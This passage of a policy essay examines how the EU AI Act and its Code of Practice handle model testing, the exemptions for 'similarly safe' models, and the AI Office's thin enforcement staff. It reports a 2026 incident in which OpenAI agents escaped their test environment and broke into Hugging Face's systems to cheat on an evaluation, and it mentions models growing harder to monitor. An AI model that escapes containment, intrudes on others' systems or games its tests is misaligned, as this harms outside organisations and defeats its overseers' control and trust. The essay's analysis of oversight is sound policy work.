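Developers release many small updates, and testing each one from scratch would waste effort. The Code therefore lightens several duties when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The developer makes this comparison for each risk and must justify it to the AI Office.

According to Samwald and colleagues, a company doesn't have to give outside evaluators access after release to study a risk for which the model is similarly safe or safer. If that applies to every risk the company identified, it can skip the usual six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the report on a similarly safe model. These exemptions are in addition to the exemption from outside evaluation before release.

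In the multitask model, cutting repetitive listed work should leave more time for other testing. The Code already lets companies cut this work by reusing earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so the similarly-safe provision mainly removes outside scrutiny, which is where unexpected findings are likely to come from. A new version might get the same biology and hacking scores as the old one but be much more persistent in working around obstacles. If the company judged similarity mainly by those scores, it could exempt the model from the scrutiny most likely to reveal the difference. Keeping some outside access for these models, even for a week or two, would take little time and effort compared with a full evaluation.

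### Holding companies to their own promises

Under California's SB 53, each large developer writes the framework that the state then holds it to. In Kaplow's terms, this works like a rule because the content is set before the company acts, although the company supplies much of that content. This makes enforcement simpler, because an official can compare what a developer did with what it promised without having to decide what the state of the art requires.

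Requiring companies to run the tests they promise could protect unusual tests that no regulator would have thought of. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, though the law does require a framework to address catastrophic risks. The EU can challenge weak promises as well as broken ones, which gives the AI Office more power to widen testing but also a much harder job.

### What the AI Office has checked so far

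The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had recommended a safety unit of 100. If the rules cover 5 to 15 providers, as the chairs wanted, 36 staff works out to about two to seven per provider, and some of these companies release several models a year.

The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It did not send these questions to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some. Stan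 notes that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer.

According to Mätzler, the AI Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other companies' models. The whistleblower channel may matter most for detecting displacement. A company is unlikely to document that managers moved half the open-ended testing team to benchmarks a month before a release, but someone on the team could report it.

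In September a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has acted more cautiously. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

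According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. But the Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

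So the AI Office has mainly been checking what companies write, though its questions are about what they do. That is a reasonable start, since an agency with few evaluators needs to know where to look. But it leaves the Office dependent on companies' honesty and their sense of what is worth reporting. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident discovered later. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company, and the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

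An open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises similarly complains that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that the EU should be able to verify providers' evaluation results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, thinks that better access would still leave out companies' decisions about what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, which nobody makes them disclose as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them.

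Disclosing why developers stopped testing would help with the narrowing of tests to what guidance covers. "We stopped after two weeks because the release date had arrived" is more informative than another benchmark score. Companies might learn to give blander reasons, but an official could at least compare them with the testing and release dates.

The Act also lets the AI Office run its own evaluations, which could do more to widen testing than any wording in the Code. If developers can't predict what the Office will look for, they have a reason to search broadly first. This would work only if the Office varied its tests and sometimes looked beyond the four specified risks. The Office has sought experts' advice on "embedded" evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.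 With 36 people, the Office could probably run such evaluations for only a few models at a time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Stan, they did it to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. The harm therefore came from a safety test, before anyone had to decide whether the model was safe to release.

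The Code's lists were not the problem, because a compliance officer who went through them would have found most of what went wrong. Cyber offence and loss of control are both among the four specified risks. Samwald and colleagues' longer lists of possible sources of risk include the capabilities to carry out cyberattacks, act autonomously and evade human oversight. They also include propensities (what a model tends to do), such as colluding with other AI systems or disregarding the law.

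The tests may be partly to blame. A score for how well agents hack measures their capability, not whether they will attack a target nobody assigned them. But the evaluation did produce evidence of that propensity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had seen models leaving their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, also describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

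The main failure was therefore in how OpenAI conducted the testing. The environment did not contain the agents, and staff did not stop when they had reason to. No public evidence shows that guidance caused either mistake, and OpenAI was tracking cyber offence as a severe risk before the Code existed. But the case shows a limit of lists, because a company can choose the right risk, run a demanding test for it and still ignore what the test reveals.

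The Code covers this situation only loosely. A near miss can oblige a signatory to reassess its framework or update its report on a model, if the event gives it reasonable grounds to doubt its earlier conclusions. The team must therefore decide during the evaluation whether an escape is serious enough to raise such doubts. A rule might work better here than a standard. "Suspend the evaluation if a model leaves its environment, and resume only when someone outside the team has approved the fix" would be easy to understand in advance, and it wouldn't need rewriting whenever models improved.

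Whether the EU could enforce such a rule is uncertain, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to those activities. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Both statements appear in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

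Other lawyers have found the boundary unclear. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

The official's position would give developers a strong reason to contain their tests, but it could also discourage realistic ones. Realistic tests of agents are the most likely to reveal unexpected behaviour, but also the most likely to harm outsiders if containment fails. A cautious legal department might prefer question sets, which carry no risk of a break-in. The Commission's November question about how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their practices could reveal whether they built safer test environments or just ran fewer realistic tests.
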